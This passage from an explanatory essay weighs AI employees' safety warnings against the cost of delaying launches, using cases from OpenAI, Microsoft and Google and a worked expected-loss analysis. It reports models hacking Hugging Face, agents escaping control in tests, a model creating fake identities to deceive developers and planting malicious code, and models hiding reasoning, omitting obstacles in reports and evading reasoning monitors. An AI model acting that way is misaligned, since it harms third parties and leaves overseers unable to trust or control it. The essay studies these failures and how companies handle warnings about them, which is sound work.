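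METR's investigation can't settle whether taking the emails seriously would have prevented the attack, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing, so OpenAI might have had such an incident even if its executives had heeded the emails. The emails are stronger evidence of how those executives treated a warning than of what caused the attack. OpenAI's later changes suggest that the complaint was sensible. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, it began monitoring everything the model does during internal development, including its written reasoning.

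The attack disrupted the release schedule that the executives had wanted to protect. OpenAI quarantined the main model, postponed large training runs and delayed Astra. It is unclear whether stronger monitoring in the spring would have caused less delay, and nobody has published an estimate. The executives could have asked for one when they received the emails.

#### OpenAI's account and California's lawsuit

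OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models resorting to unacceptable strategies on hard tasks. Fixing a security flaw closes one route but doesn't stop a persistent model from trying others.

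OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to the employees' warning by saying that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has dedicated channels for reporting them. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the New York Times report, adds that he acknowledged a need to improve faster. According to employees cited in the same summary, Altman was not deeply involved in security and left most daily decisions about it to the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey. In October, OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers who had helped investigate the attack, a dispute covered by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

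California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, failing to monitor its experiments adequately and misleading the public about safety. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI worked "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", which is close to what the two employees had told their executives.

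The state also argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The emails could help it show that OpenAI knew its monitoring was weak. That alone wouldn't show that the company should have foreseen hundreds of agents attacking another business, a claim the alerts in May and June may support better. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

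California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take any profits from the alleged violations, and fine each of the two defendants $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A different count could produce a much larger sum, but the orders will probably matter more to the company than the fines.

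### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Unlike the GPT-4o testers and Ruth, Shane Jones had evidence that anyone could see. Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, began testing the company's Copilot Designer in late 2023. The tool makes pictures from written requests using OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. He did not work on the product, which was already available to the public. CNBC reported in March 2024 that he had found it producing violent and sexualised images, sometimes in response to requests that mentioned neither violence nor sex.

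This means Jones was reporting a demonstrated defect more than a speculative one, although it was still uncertain how many people would see such pictures and how much harm they would do. He reported it inside Microsoft in December 2023. By his account, the company acknowledged the problem, left the product available and referred him to OpenAI. When OpenAI did not reply, he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking its board to withdraw DALL-E 3. He took the letter down after Microsoft's lawyers told him to.

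Jones then wrote to US senators in January 2024, and to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, in March. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to add a warning to the product and stop rating the Android app as suitable for everyone.

Microsoft disputed part of his case, saying in January that it had investigated the techniques he reported and found that they did not bypass its safety filters. That may well have been true, but it only partly answers him, because a filter can work as intended and still let through a disturbing picture that it was never designed to block. In March Microsoft said that it had robust internal channels for investigating such reports and appreciated employees' efforts to test its technology.

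In January 2024, explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely online, and the news site 404 Media traced them to a group whose members used Microsoft's image generator. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the images and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters, but it strengthened the filters as a precaution.

Within days of CNBC's March report, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts named in it, though CNBC found that others still produced violent pictures. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, says that Microsoft updated some safety features but never took the product off the market. AIWI credits Jones's public campaign with the updates. The timing supports this, at least for the prompts named in the report, though AIWI did not check its account with the companies. Microsoft evidently never accepted that a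 product with this defect should be withdrawn until it was fixed.

### Ryan Beiermeister and ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI employees had argued about sexual chatbots long before anyone proposed an adult mode for ChatGPT. In 2020 the company supplied the language model behind Replika, an app in which many users fell in love with artificial companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, worried about emotionally vulnerable people relying on its technology. She tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed answers. Other employees thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

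In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems associated with ChatGPT and would soon allow erotic conversations for adults. Ryan Beiermeister, who led the team that set the rules for using its products, opposed the plan. She also raised concerns about the company's safeguards against child exploitation, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, which cites a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report.

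Unlike Jones, Beiermeister objected before the product reached the public, so nobody could yet show that the new mode had harmed anyone. But OpenAI could test for some of the problems that worried her, such as how often its age checks mistook a teenager for an adult or how often its filters let forbidden material through. It was harder to find out in advance whether erotic chatbots would make lonely adults lonelier. OpenAI said it would consult a new council of outside experts about users' well-being.

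The executives' response to Beiermeister is not publicly known. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, alleging sex discrimination against a male colleague. She denies the allegation. OpenAI told the Journal that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Given the order of events, OpenAI could have dismissed her either for opposing adult mode or for discriminating against a colleague. An outsider would need to know whether the discrimination complaint came before her objections, whether the investigator was independent of the people promoting adult mode, and how OpenAI had treated others who faced similar accusations. Without those facts, it would be unfair to call the dismissal retaliation or to treat OpenAI's statement as settling the matter. Whatever the reason, other employees who disliked the plan saw one of its senior opponents leave, and they may have concluded that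 objecting was risky.

OpenAI missed its original launch date of December 2025. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. This was the outcome Beiermeister had wanted, but it does not prove her right, because OpenAI may have had commercial reasons too. While shelved, the feature also could not produce the evidence that might have settled the argument.

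### What the four cases have in common, and where they differ

Stronger evidence did not reliably get employees a better response. Jones could show his managers the pictures, yet Microsoft left the tool available. The GPT-4o testers had only an impression, but OpenAI at least considered stopping the launch because of it. This may be mainly because OpenAI had asked the testers for their opinion as part of its launch process, whereas Jones was criticising another team's product in his spare time. Ruth's position is closer to Jones's, so she might do well to persuade one of the official testers to try her assistant over a long conversation.

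In the three cases where harm or embarrassment followed, the companies made their clearest changes after outsiders had seen the problem. OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o after users ridiculed the new one, and tightened its testing after the attack on Hugging Face. Microsoft blocked specific requests after a news report listed them. This pattern partly reflects which cases become public, since a warning that a company quietly acts on rarely makes the news. Even so, in each case people inside the company had seen at least part of the problem before outsiders did.

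The companies also had options between carrying on and cancelling. OpenAI could have kept HH in a small trial for another week while somebody wrote a basic test for flattery. It could have paused one cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June without pausing its other work. Microsoft could have changed an age rating in an afternoon. Such options are easier to see in hindsight, and a company that took one for every complaint would move slowly. But the executives who answered the two emails seem to have treated extra monitoring as a threat to the release date. They might have started by asking how much monitoring they could add without any delay.

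The cases differ most in how much the company could undo. OpenAI replaced HH in about a day. It could not as easily retrieve Hugging Face's private data from the agents or restore trust in its tests, and Microsoft could not recall pictures that people had already copied. "We can always roll it back" is a much better answer to a worry about an annoying personality than to one about stolen data. It is a weak answer to Ruth, because a rollback would change the assistant but would not by itself help a user whose delusion it had confirmed for three months.

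The Hugging Face attack also happened before any launch. OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved, so a review only of whether a product was safe to sell would have come too late or never happened. The two employees had objected at the right time, while the company was still deciding how to run its tests.

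## How often are such warnings right, and what does holding a product back cost?

Roger Boisjoly was right about the cold, and the two OpenAI employees were right about the monitoring. But these cases are well known because something went wrong. When engineers fear for a flight and it lands safely, no presidential commission takes their testimony. The well-known cases therefore can't show that worried employees are usually right.

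### Why famous cases cannot give a success rate

News coverage can make employees' safety concerns seem right far more often than they are. Suppose employees across an industry raise 1,000 speculative concerns in a year, and 20 of them are correct. If newspapers eventually report half of the correct concerns but only one in 200 of the mistaken ones, readers will see ten correct concerns and about five mistaken ones. Judging from the coverage, they will think about two in three concerns are correct, when the true figure is one in 50.

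Published collections have the same problem. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* includes 22 of the more than 70 cases the initiative reviewed, six of them with named whistleblowers. All six led to some change at the company. These cases can help an insider see what might happen next, but they can't show that speaking up usually works, because insiders who got nowhere are much less likely to have a public story. A company may also change a product just to end bad publicity, so a change doesn't prove that the warning was correct.

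Some correct warnings also go unrecognized. If a company fixes a problem before launch, no harm follows and the warning looks like a false alarm. If it launches and the harm is scattered, as it would be with Ruth's assistant, nobody may trace it to the product. Still, warnings are probably right much less often than the famous cases suggest, because most worries about rare harms come to nothing and are forgotten. To measure how often they are right, a company would have to log every concern before launch, including the silly ones, and check each one a year or two later. No AI company seems to have published such a log.

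### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

Even a complete log would need careful readers, because once people know what happened, they think it was more predictable than it was. This is called hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a passage about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Students who did not know the ending gave a Gurkha victory 21 per cent, while those told that the Gurkhas had won gave it 38 per cent. In a follow-up, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they had not known the ending, and they could not do it.

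People tend to rate a decision as better when it turns out well, which is called outcome bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five studies of it in 1988. In one case, a surgeon offered a heart patient a bypass operation that kills 8 per cent of such patients. Participants thought the surgeon had decided better if the patient lived than if he died, although they knew everything the surgeon had known. When asked, they said outcomes should not affect such ratings. A 2023 replication with 692 people found that ratings were about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher after good outcomes than after bad ones, even among people who said outcomes should not count.

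If Ruth's company launches, people will judge her and her manager by the outcome, even though he would have made the same decision on the same evidence either way. If users come to harm, her warning will seem obvious and he will seem reckless; otherwise, she will seem a nuisance and he will seem sensible.

Judging employees by how often their warnings come true is particularly unfair to people who warn about unlikely harms. Suppose Ruth raises twenty concerns over her career, each with a 5 per cent chance of being right, and she judges those chances correctly. About nineteen of them will come to nothing, and there is a 36 per cent chance that all twenty will. A company that judges her by this record will stop listening to her, even though a one-in-twenty chance of serious harm is worth knowing about.

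### The nearest available base rates

Companies do keep statistics on internal reports of misconduct. NAVEX, which supplies ethics hotlines, found that its median customer confirmed the alleged conduct in 45 per cent of the reports it resolved in 2023. About half of all reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Ruth alleges no misconduct, so the 45 per cent figure is almost no use for estimating her chances of being right.

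Formal dissents at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) look more promising because they concern technical hazards. An NRC employee can file a "differing professional opinion," which a panel reviews. The agency publishes many of the closed cases, but a success rate is hard to calculate from them.

In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, warned that cracked tubes in steam generators might fail during an accident. An advisory committee reviewed his case in 2001 and agreed with him on some points and with the agency on others. The NRC then added several of the open questions to its research plans. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the reactors should shut down until the operator showed that they could withstand shaking from newly studied faults. The agency rejected his view the following year and then rejected his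 appeal. These reviews established only whether reviewers found the arguments persuasive, so counting Hopenfeld as half a success and Peck as a failure would not show whether their warnings were right, and it might be decades before a strong earthquake tests Peck's claim.

The people who file these dissents also differ from Ruth. They are specialists disputing an official position on equipment with a long operating record, and they put their names to a formal case. Weak concerns mostly drop out before that stage. An AI company therefore can't take a percentage from these cases and apply it to a hunch about a new product. It can learn something from launches that companies held back, although there are few of them and none shows what would have happened if the company had gone ahead.

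### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text in plausible prose. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It therefore staged the release, more by model size than by number of users. It first published only the smallest of four versions, about a twelfth the size of the largest, then larger ones in May and August and the full model in November.

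When OpenAI released the largest version, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Outside partners had used the nine months to study the model. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest. The small difference suggested that releasing the largest version would add little danger. A group at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

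Many researchers complained that OpenAI was getting publicity for a supposedly dangerous model while preventing others from checking its claims. Two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, rebuilt the full-sized model for about $50,000 worth of computing and published it in August, more than two months before OpenAI released its own. Another team, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, built a similar fake-news generator called Grover and found that Grover itself was the best detector of its articles, with 92 per cent accuracy. If that holds more widely, withholding a model also deprives others of the best tool for detecting what it generates.

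Outside researchers lost up to nine months of access because of the delay. OpenAI lost little, because it was not selling GPT-2. The delay probably prevented little misuse, since no wave of misuse followed the full release. Still, the fear was more reasonable than its critics allowed. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had shut down five covert influence operations that were using its later models to write posts and articles, though none had gained much of an audience. Its staff had been right about the type of misuse but wrong about which model would make it practical, so their warning doesn't fit neatly into a count of true and false alarms.

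### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

Google had much more to lose. Two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, helped build a chatbot called Meena, which the company described in January 2020. In March 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had repeatedly refused to let outsiders use it or the public try it, saying it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Google also had a commercial reason for caution, because a chatbot that answers questions directly might draw people away from search results and the advertisements beside them.

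Shazeer and De Freitas left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented personalities. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had no public rival to it. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, in a deal that also brought the two researchers back. That sum is perhaps the closest available estimate of what Google's caution cost, though it also paid for several years of the start-up's work.

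Google kept its own chatbot from the public for three years, but the technology reached people anyway. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of the start-up's characters. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The case shows how a harm can reach the public through a less cautious company, though nobody can say whether he would have been safer with a Google product.

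After ChatGPT succeeded, Google hurried to release its own chatbot, Bard, and launched it as an experiment in March 2023. Bloomberg reported the next month that employees who tested Bard before launch had called it a "pathological liar" and that one had asked the company not to release it. Some said its scuba diving advice could get people killed. According to the same report, the head of Google's AI governance team overruled an internal risk evaluation that had found Bard unready. Three years of caution had evidently not produced a chatbot that these testers trusted, and the company felt it had no time left to build one.

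### GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent case for studying what a company gives up by holding back a product, although the decision was based on test scores and not a hunch. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called it a rare instance of a major developer dropping a release for safety. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help, but it sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. An Associated Press story in Japan Today, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI saw a conflict between the model's greater persistence and its unauthorised behaviour. The persistence that customers would have paid for also made the model risky.

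The announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual conference for developers. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and investors had already been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. OpenAI does not appear to have published an estimate of lost sales. Users had a fairly short wait for the successor, which came out on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have appeared in October (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). On a test of multi-step professional work, the successor scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, at less than a third of the cost. Customers presumably missed smaller gains of the same kind while they waited.

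The hold did not stop all of OpenAI's other work either. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers the safety tests of GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series. Jackson notes that OpenAI also planned to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions, so it gave up the release more than the work behind it.

It is harder to say what the hold prevented, because people kept using GPT-6 Astra, which also had problems. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model had never gone beyond its authorised target in a new test based on the Hugging Face attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards. Later that September, however, Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, according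 to Jackson. It created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

The successor was not clearly safer. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model. The successor performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Leaving out obstacles is worryingly similar to the dishonesty about its own actions that helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. An outsider would need scores for GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor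 on the same tests to know how much the wait improved safety.

OpenAI's decision looks sound given what it knew in September. If GPT-6.1 Astra behaved in ordinary use as it had in testing, the hold spared users several weeks of an agent that overstepped its instructions more often and admitted it less often. It is unknown whether the hold prevented anything serious.

### The case against accommodating every concern

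These three holds all had downsides, and only the last plausibly prevented much harm. A company that tested, altered or delayed a product for every worried employee would face such downsides constantly, and so would its customers. Going a week without a cheaper model is a small loss, but going a month without a tool that helps doctors diagnose illness could lead to deaths, so delay isn't automatically the safe choice.

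Another objection is that careful companies will fall behind careless ones. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic warn that China could overtake American companies, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. Jackson, who approves of OpenAI's decision, also expects rivals to exploit any delay, and concludes that governments should decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Google's experience shows that this worry is justified. But every company can use this argument to justify any launch, and if they all do, competition will set the safety standard for the whole industry.

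Holding a product back would put a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals agreed to the same rules. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Sam Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with staff in September, though rivals might be hard to persuade. Later that month OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models anyway. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI said its pause hurt it competitively and wants developers to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed thresholds. Such agreements matter most for decisions about whole generations of models. Ruth, by contrast, is asking for three weeks of testing on one feature, and few customers would leave if the company shipped it switched off in the meantime.

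Large companies also have so many employees that someone will object to almost anything. If each of 1,000 people has a 0.5 per cent chance of raising a concern about a launch, there is a 99 per cent chance of at least one. If any objection could stop the product, the company would rarely release anything, and an employee who disliked a rival team's project could block it by claiming to have a safety concern. This is a good reason not to give every employee a veto, but a much weaker reason to refuse them a hearing. In Toyota's factories, any worker on the line can pull a cord to report a problem. A team leader comes at once, and the line stops only if the two of them can't fix the problem within the time allotted to that step. An AI company could similarly entitle anyone who objects to a brief review by someone competent, who would decide whether the concern deserved further investigation.

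People may also start to ignore real warnings if too many others prove false. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that more people died in places where recent warnings had more often been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. Managers who have delayed four launches over false alarms may well ignore the fifth warning.

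The comparison with tornadoes is limited because a resident who hears a siren can only take shelter or not, while a manager can ask Ruth for her reasons and choose a small response, such as spending an afternoon reading long conversations from the internal trial. People lose patience with false alarms more slowly when each one takes an afternoon rather than a month. And if the research on employee silence is right, most companies are far from hearing too many warnings.

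Together these objections make a convincing case against delaying for everyone who asks, but they don't show that a company can safely dismiss a concern before finding out what checking it would take. How much delay a given chance of harm justifies is partly arithmetic, which the next section covers.

### A warning that nobody can score yet

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on accounts from more than two dozen people, reports that in late November 2026 many employees of the two companies feared their unreleased models could not be released safely. These sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for it. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models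 altogether. Several employees of frontier AI companies said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold models back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the early training of one model to improve security. The spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a fair criticism of some insiders' preference for reserving the strongest models for the companies' own use.

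Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but we can't tell from them what share of the two workforces agrees, and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter. A larger problem is that no likely outcome would show whether the employees were right. If the companies never release the models, the warning will go untested. If they release them and a year passes without a disaster, the employees may have been wrong, the safeguards may have worked, or everyone may have been lucky. If a disaster follows, it will look inevitable in hindsight.

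Better tests may not help much either. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. If so, a dangerous model would pass, and a clean result would hardly lower the chance that the researcher is right. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning makes the fear impossible to refute, which should bother people whether or not they share it. The fear could still be correct, especially since the newest released model already shows more signs of recognising tests than the one before it.

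The employees could make part of their warning checkable by writing down now which model they mean, what they expect it to do, how likely that is and by what date. For example, "This model will get past its monitors at least once before March" can turn out to be wrong. The companies will keep using these models internally whether or not they release them, so some of those forecasts would be tested even if a launch is held back.

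## How should a small chance of serious harm be weighed against a delay?

Suppose Ruth and her manager stop arguing about proof and write down rough numbers. They put the chance that she is right at 2 per cent. If she is right and the company launches anyway, they expect $500 million of harm, based on 500 people hurt at $1 million each. Each week of delay costs $3 million.

Ruth's colleagues have cut her test to two weeks, but it needs the finished product, so running it would delay the launch by two weeks. The test catches a real fault 80 per cent of the time, and when there is no fault, it raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. Fixing whatever it flags costs $5 million, and nobody can start a fix until the test shows what to change. All these figures are invented.

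### Expected loss

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. It is roughly what a company would lose per decision if it faced the same choice many times. If Ruth's company launches now, its decision carries an expected loss of 2 per cent of $500 million, or $10 million. Testing first has three costs:

| | Launch now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of delay | $0 | $6 million |
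| Repairs after a flag | $0 | $0.57 million |
| Harm still expected | $10 million | $2 million |
| Total | $10 million | $8.57 million |

The smaller figures come from averaging over 1,000 hypothetical concerns like Ruth's, 20 of which are real. The test flags 16 of the real concerns and 98 of the 980 unfounded ones, leading to 114 repairs at $5 million each. Averaged across all 1,000 concerns, that is $0.57 million per concern. The four real faults that the test misses cause $500 million of harm each, which averages $2 million per concern.

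Testing is therefore better by only $1.43 million, although each of them probably thinks the other's choice is obviously wrong.

In symbols, let p be the chance that the concern is real, H the harm, C the cost of the delay, F the cost of a fix, d the test's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. Launching now costs pH. Testing first costs C + F[pd + (1 − p)f] + p(1 − d)H. The two are equal when

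p = (C + fF) / (dH − (d − f)F)

With these numbers the break-even point is about 1.6 per cent, or one chance in 61. The break-even point is often more useful than the totals, because people who disagree about whether the chance is 2 or 10 per cent may still agree that it is above 1.6 per cent.

Of the 886 concerns that pass the test, four are real, so a clean result lowers the chance that Ruth is right to about 0.45 per cent. The remaining expected harm is about $2.3 million, less than the cost of another week of delay, so the company should launch, and Ruth has a decent reason to accept that. Of the 114 concerns that the test flags, 16 are real, so a flag raises the chance to about 14 per cent. Her manager should then pay for the $5 million fix, even though the flag is probably a false alarm, because the expected harm is 14 per cent of $500 million, or $70 million.

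### What is it worth to find out?

The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when the person making it learns something first. If Ruth's company could find out instantly and for free whether she was right, it would pay $5 million for a fix in 2 per cent of cases and nothing otherwise. Its expected loss would fall from $10 million to $0.1 million, so the information is worth $9.9 million. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide to bringing medical tests to market, treats this value of perfect information as an upper limit on spending for further research.

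Ruth's test is less reliable than a perfect test. It would be worth $7.43 million if it took no time, but each week of delay costs $3 million, so it is worth running only if it delays the launch by less than about two and a half weeks.

A quicker test can be better even if it misses more. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to toxicity tests for chemicals, subtracting the cost of a delayed decision from the usual value of a test. In its illustrative cases, the time a test took strongly affected its worth. In Ruth's case, a one-week test that caught only 60 per cent of real faults, with the same rate of false alarms, would reduce the expected loss to $7.55 million, a million less than with the slower, more accurate test.

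The method can also show that testing isn't worthwhile. Hagiwara and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found studies following rodents for their whole lives were not worth the cost for most chemicals.

Most of the cost in Ruth's case comes from the timing of the test. If the company could run the same test two weeks earlier, on a nearly finished version, the launch would not be delayed. The expected loss would be $2.57 million, and the test would be worth running even if there were only a one in 800 chance that Ruth was right.

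A test result is worthless if it can't change what the company does. If the company would launch even after the test flagged a problem, testing first costs $6 million in delay plus the full $10 million of expected harm. Ordering a test only to calm an employee, with no intention of acting on the result, is therefore the most expensive option considered so far.

A high enough chance of harm may also mean that the company should stop testing and change the product. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model by McCardle in which someone deciding whether to adopt a new technology can pay for more information. The best policy has two thresholds. The person adopts the technology above the upper one, rejects it below the lower one, and keeps gathering information in between. Suppose Ruth's company could drop the assistant's memory at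 a cost of $20 million in lost sales. It should launch if the chance of harm is below 1.6 per cent, test if it is between 1.6 and 13 per cent, and drop the memory without testing first if it is higher.

### When other people bear the harm

Users and their families would bear much of the $500 million loss, which the calculation so far has assigned entirely to the company. If only a fifth reaches the company, through lawsuits and lost customers, its expected cost is $2 million if it launches now and $6.97 million if it tests first. Its break-even point rises from 1.6 to about 8.5 per cent.

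At any probability between those two figures, the company will launch even though society would be better off with the test. Ruth's manager can be honest and caring, correctly calculate the result using the company's real costs, and still get an answer that is wrong for everyone else. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for whole industries. In its model, the market adopts a risky technology inefficiently when firms don't account for all the damage to society.

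One remedy is to make the company pay for the harm it causes. Principle 16 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) holds that the polluter should, in principle, bear the cost of pollution. If a court could reliably charge Ruth's company for all the harm, its break-even point would return to 1.6 per cent. But courts can't charge for harm that nobody traces to the product, and they can't collect more than a company has. A small start-up therefore stands to lose less in a huge disaster than a rich company does, roughly the opposite of what one would want.

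An employee who counts the possible harm to outsiders also has to count the benefits they lose during a delay. The company's figure of $3 million a week covers only its own lost profit. If the full cost to society were $9 million a week, society's break-even point would be about 4.7 per cent, and the test would no longer be justified at 2 per cent.

### Twenty small concerns

Ruth's concern is probably not the only one. Suppose her colleagues raise twenty about the same product, each independent of the others and with a 2 per cent chance of being real. The chance that at least one is real is about 33 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰), even though a manager who looked at each separately could reasonably call it unlikely and move on.

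If each real fault would do $500 million of harm, launching now has an expected loss of $200 million. If the company could run all twenty tests in the same two weeks, it would pay for the delay only once, and its expected loss would fall to about $57 million. The tests would raise two or three flags on average, most of them false. When tests share a delay like this, the company should test concerns with as little as a 0.2 per cent chance of being real.

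The 33 per cent figure holds only if the concerns are unrelated. If all twenty came from one doubt, for example that nobody had tested long conversations, they would tend to be right or wrong together. The chance that at least one was real could then be as low as 2 per cent, but in that case, if one were real, all twenty would be. Either way, someone has to look at the whole list before dismissing the items on it.

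### Harms that cannot be undone

Waiting is worth more when a decision is permanent. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains this with a forest that a country can either keep or clear for farming. Clearing is permanent, and nobody yet knows how valuable the forest is. Keeping it is worth 320 units if it turns out to hold valuable genetic information, but only 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. If both outcomes are equally likely, a country that waits to find out gets 230 on average, compared with 190 if it promises now to keep the forest forever.

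The gain from keeping a choice open while learning more is called option value in finance and quasi-option value in environmental economics. The OECD defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the best commitment available now. For Ruth's company, it is $1.43 million, the difference in expected value between testing first and launching now, assuming that cancelling the product would be worse than either. If nobody will know more in two weeks than they do today, the company gains nothing by waiting.

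How an AI company releases a model determines whether it can withdraw it later. A hosted model runs on the company's own computers, so the company can change it or switch it off. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can copy them and run the model, and the company can't get them back. Suppose Ruth's assistant is hosted, and the company would notice the harm and withdraw the assistant after a tenth of the damage, reducing the harm at stake to $50 million. Launching now would then have an expected cost of $1 million, compared with $6.77 million for testing first, so the company should launch and watch closely. With published weights, the full $500 million would be at stake, and the test would be worth running.

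The hosted figure applies only if the company would notice the damage in time and could stop it by withdrawing the product. Neither is likely for the harm Ruth is concerned about, so the company should use a figure much closer to $500 million.

#### Can the company learn without launching?

The classic argument for waiting comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Hanemann points out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that they assumed information about the consequences would arrive with time, whether or not anyone built anything. This assumption holds for Ruth's test, which uses simulated users, but not if only real users can reveal the problem.

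*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a release over two periods, in which wider use in the first makes any harm more likely to be discovered before the second. In one example, the harm would be three times the benefit, and the second period counts nine-tenths as much as the first. If nothing could be learned, a full release would be worthwhile up to a 33 per cent chance of harm. If the release can reveal the harm and can be reversed, the limit rises to about 49 per cent, because the harm would last only one period. If the release can't be reversed, a full release is best only up to about 21 per cent, and a partial release is better somewhat above that.

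Gans therefore concludes that the need to learn often favours faster adoption of AI, especially when adoption is reversible. He also notes that laboratory tests can miss how people change their behaviour once a product is widely used, which is a fair objection to Ruth's simulated users. But in his model, harm from a full release always becomes apparent within one period. If a harm is slow and hard to trace, launching the product may hurt people without teaching the company much.

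In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They point out that some side effects become visible only after enough time, however widely people use the technology.

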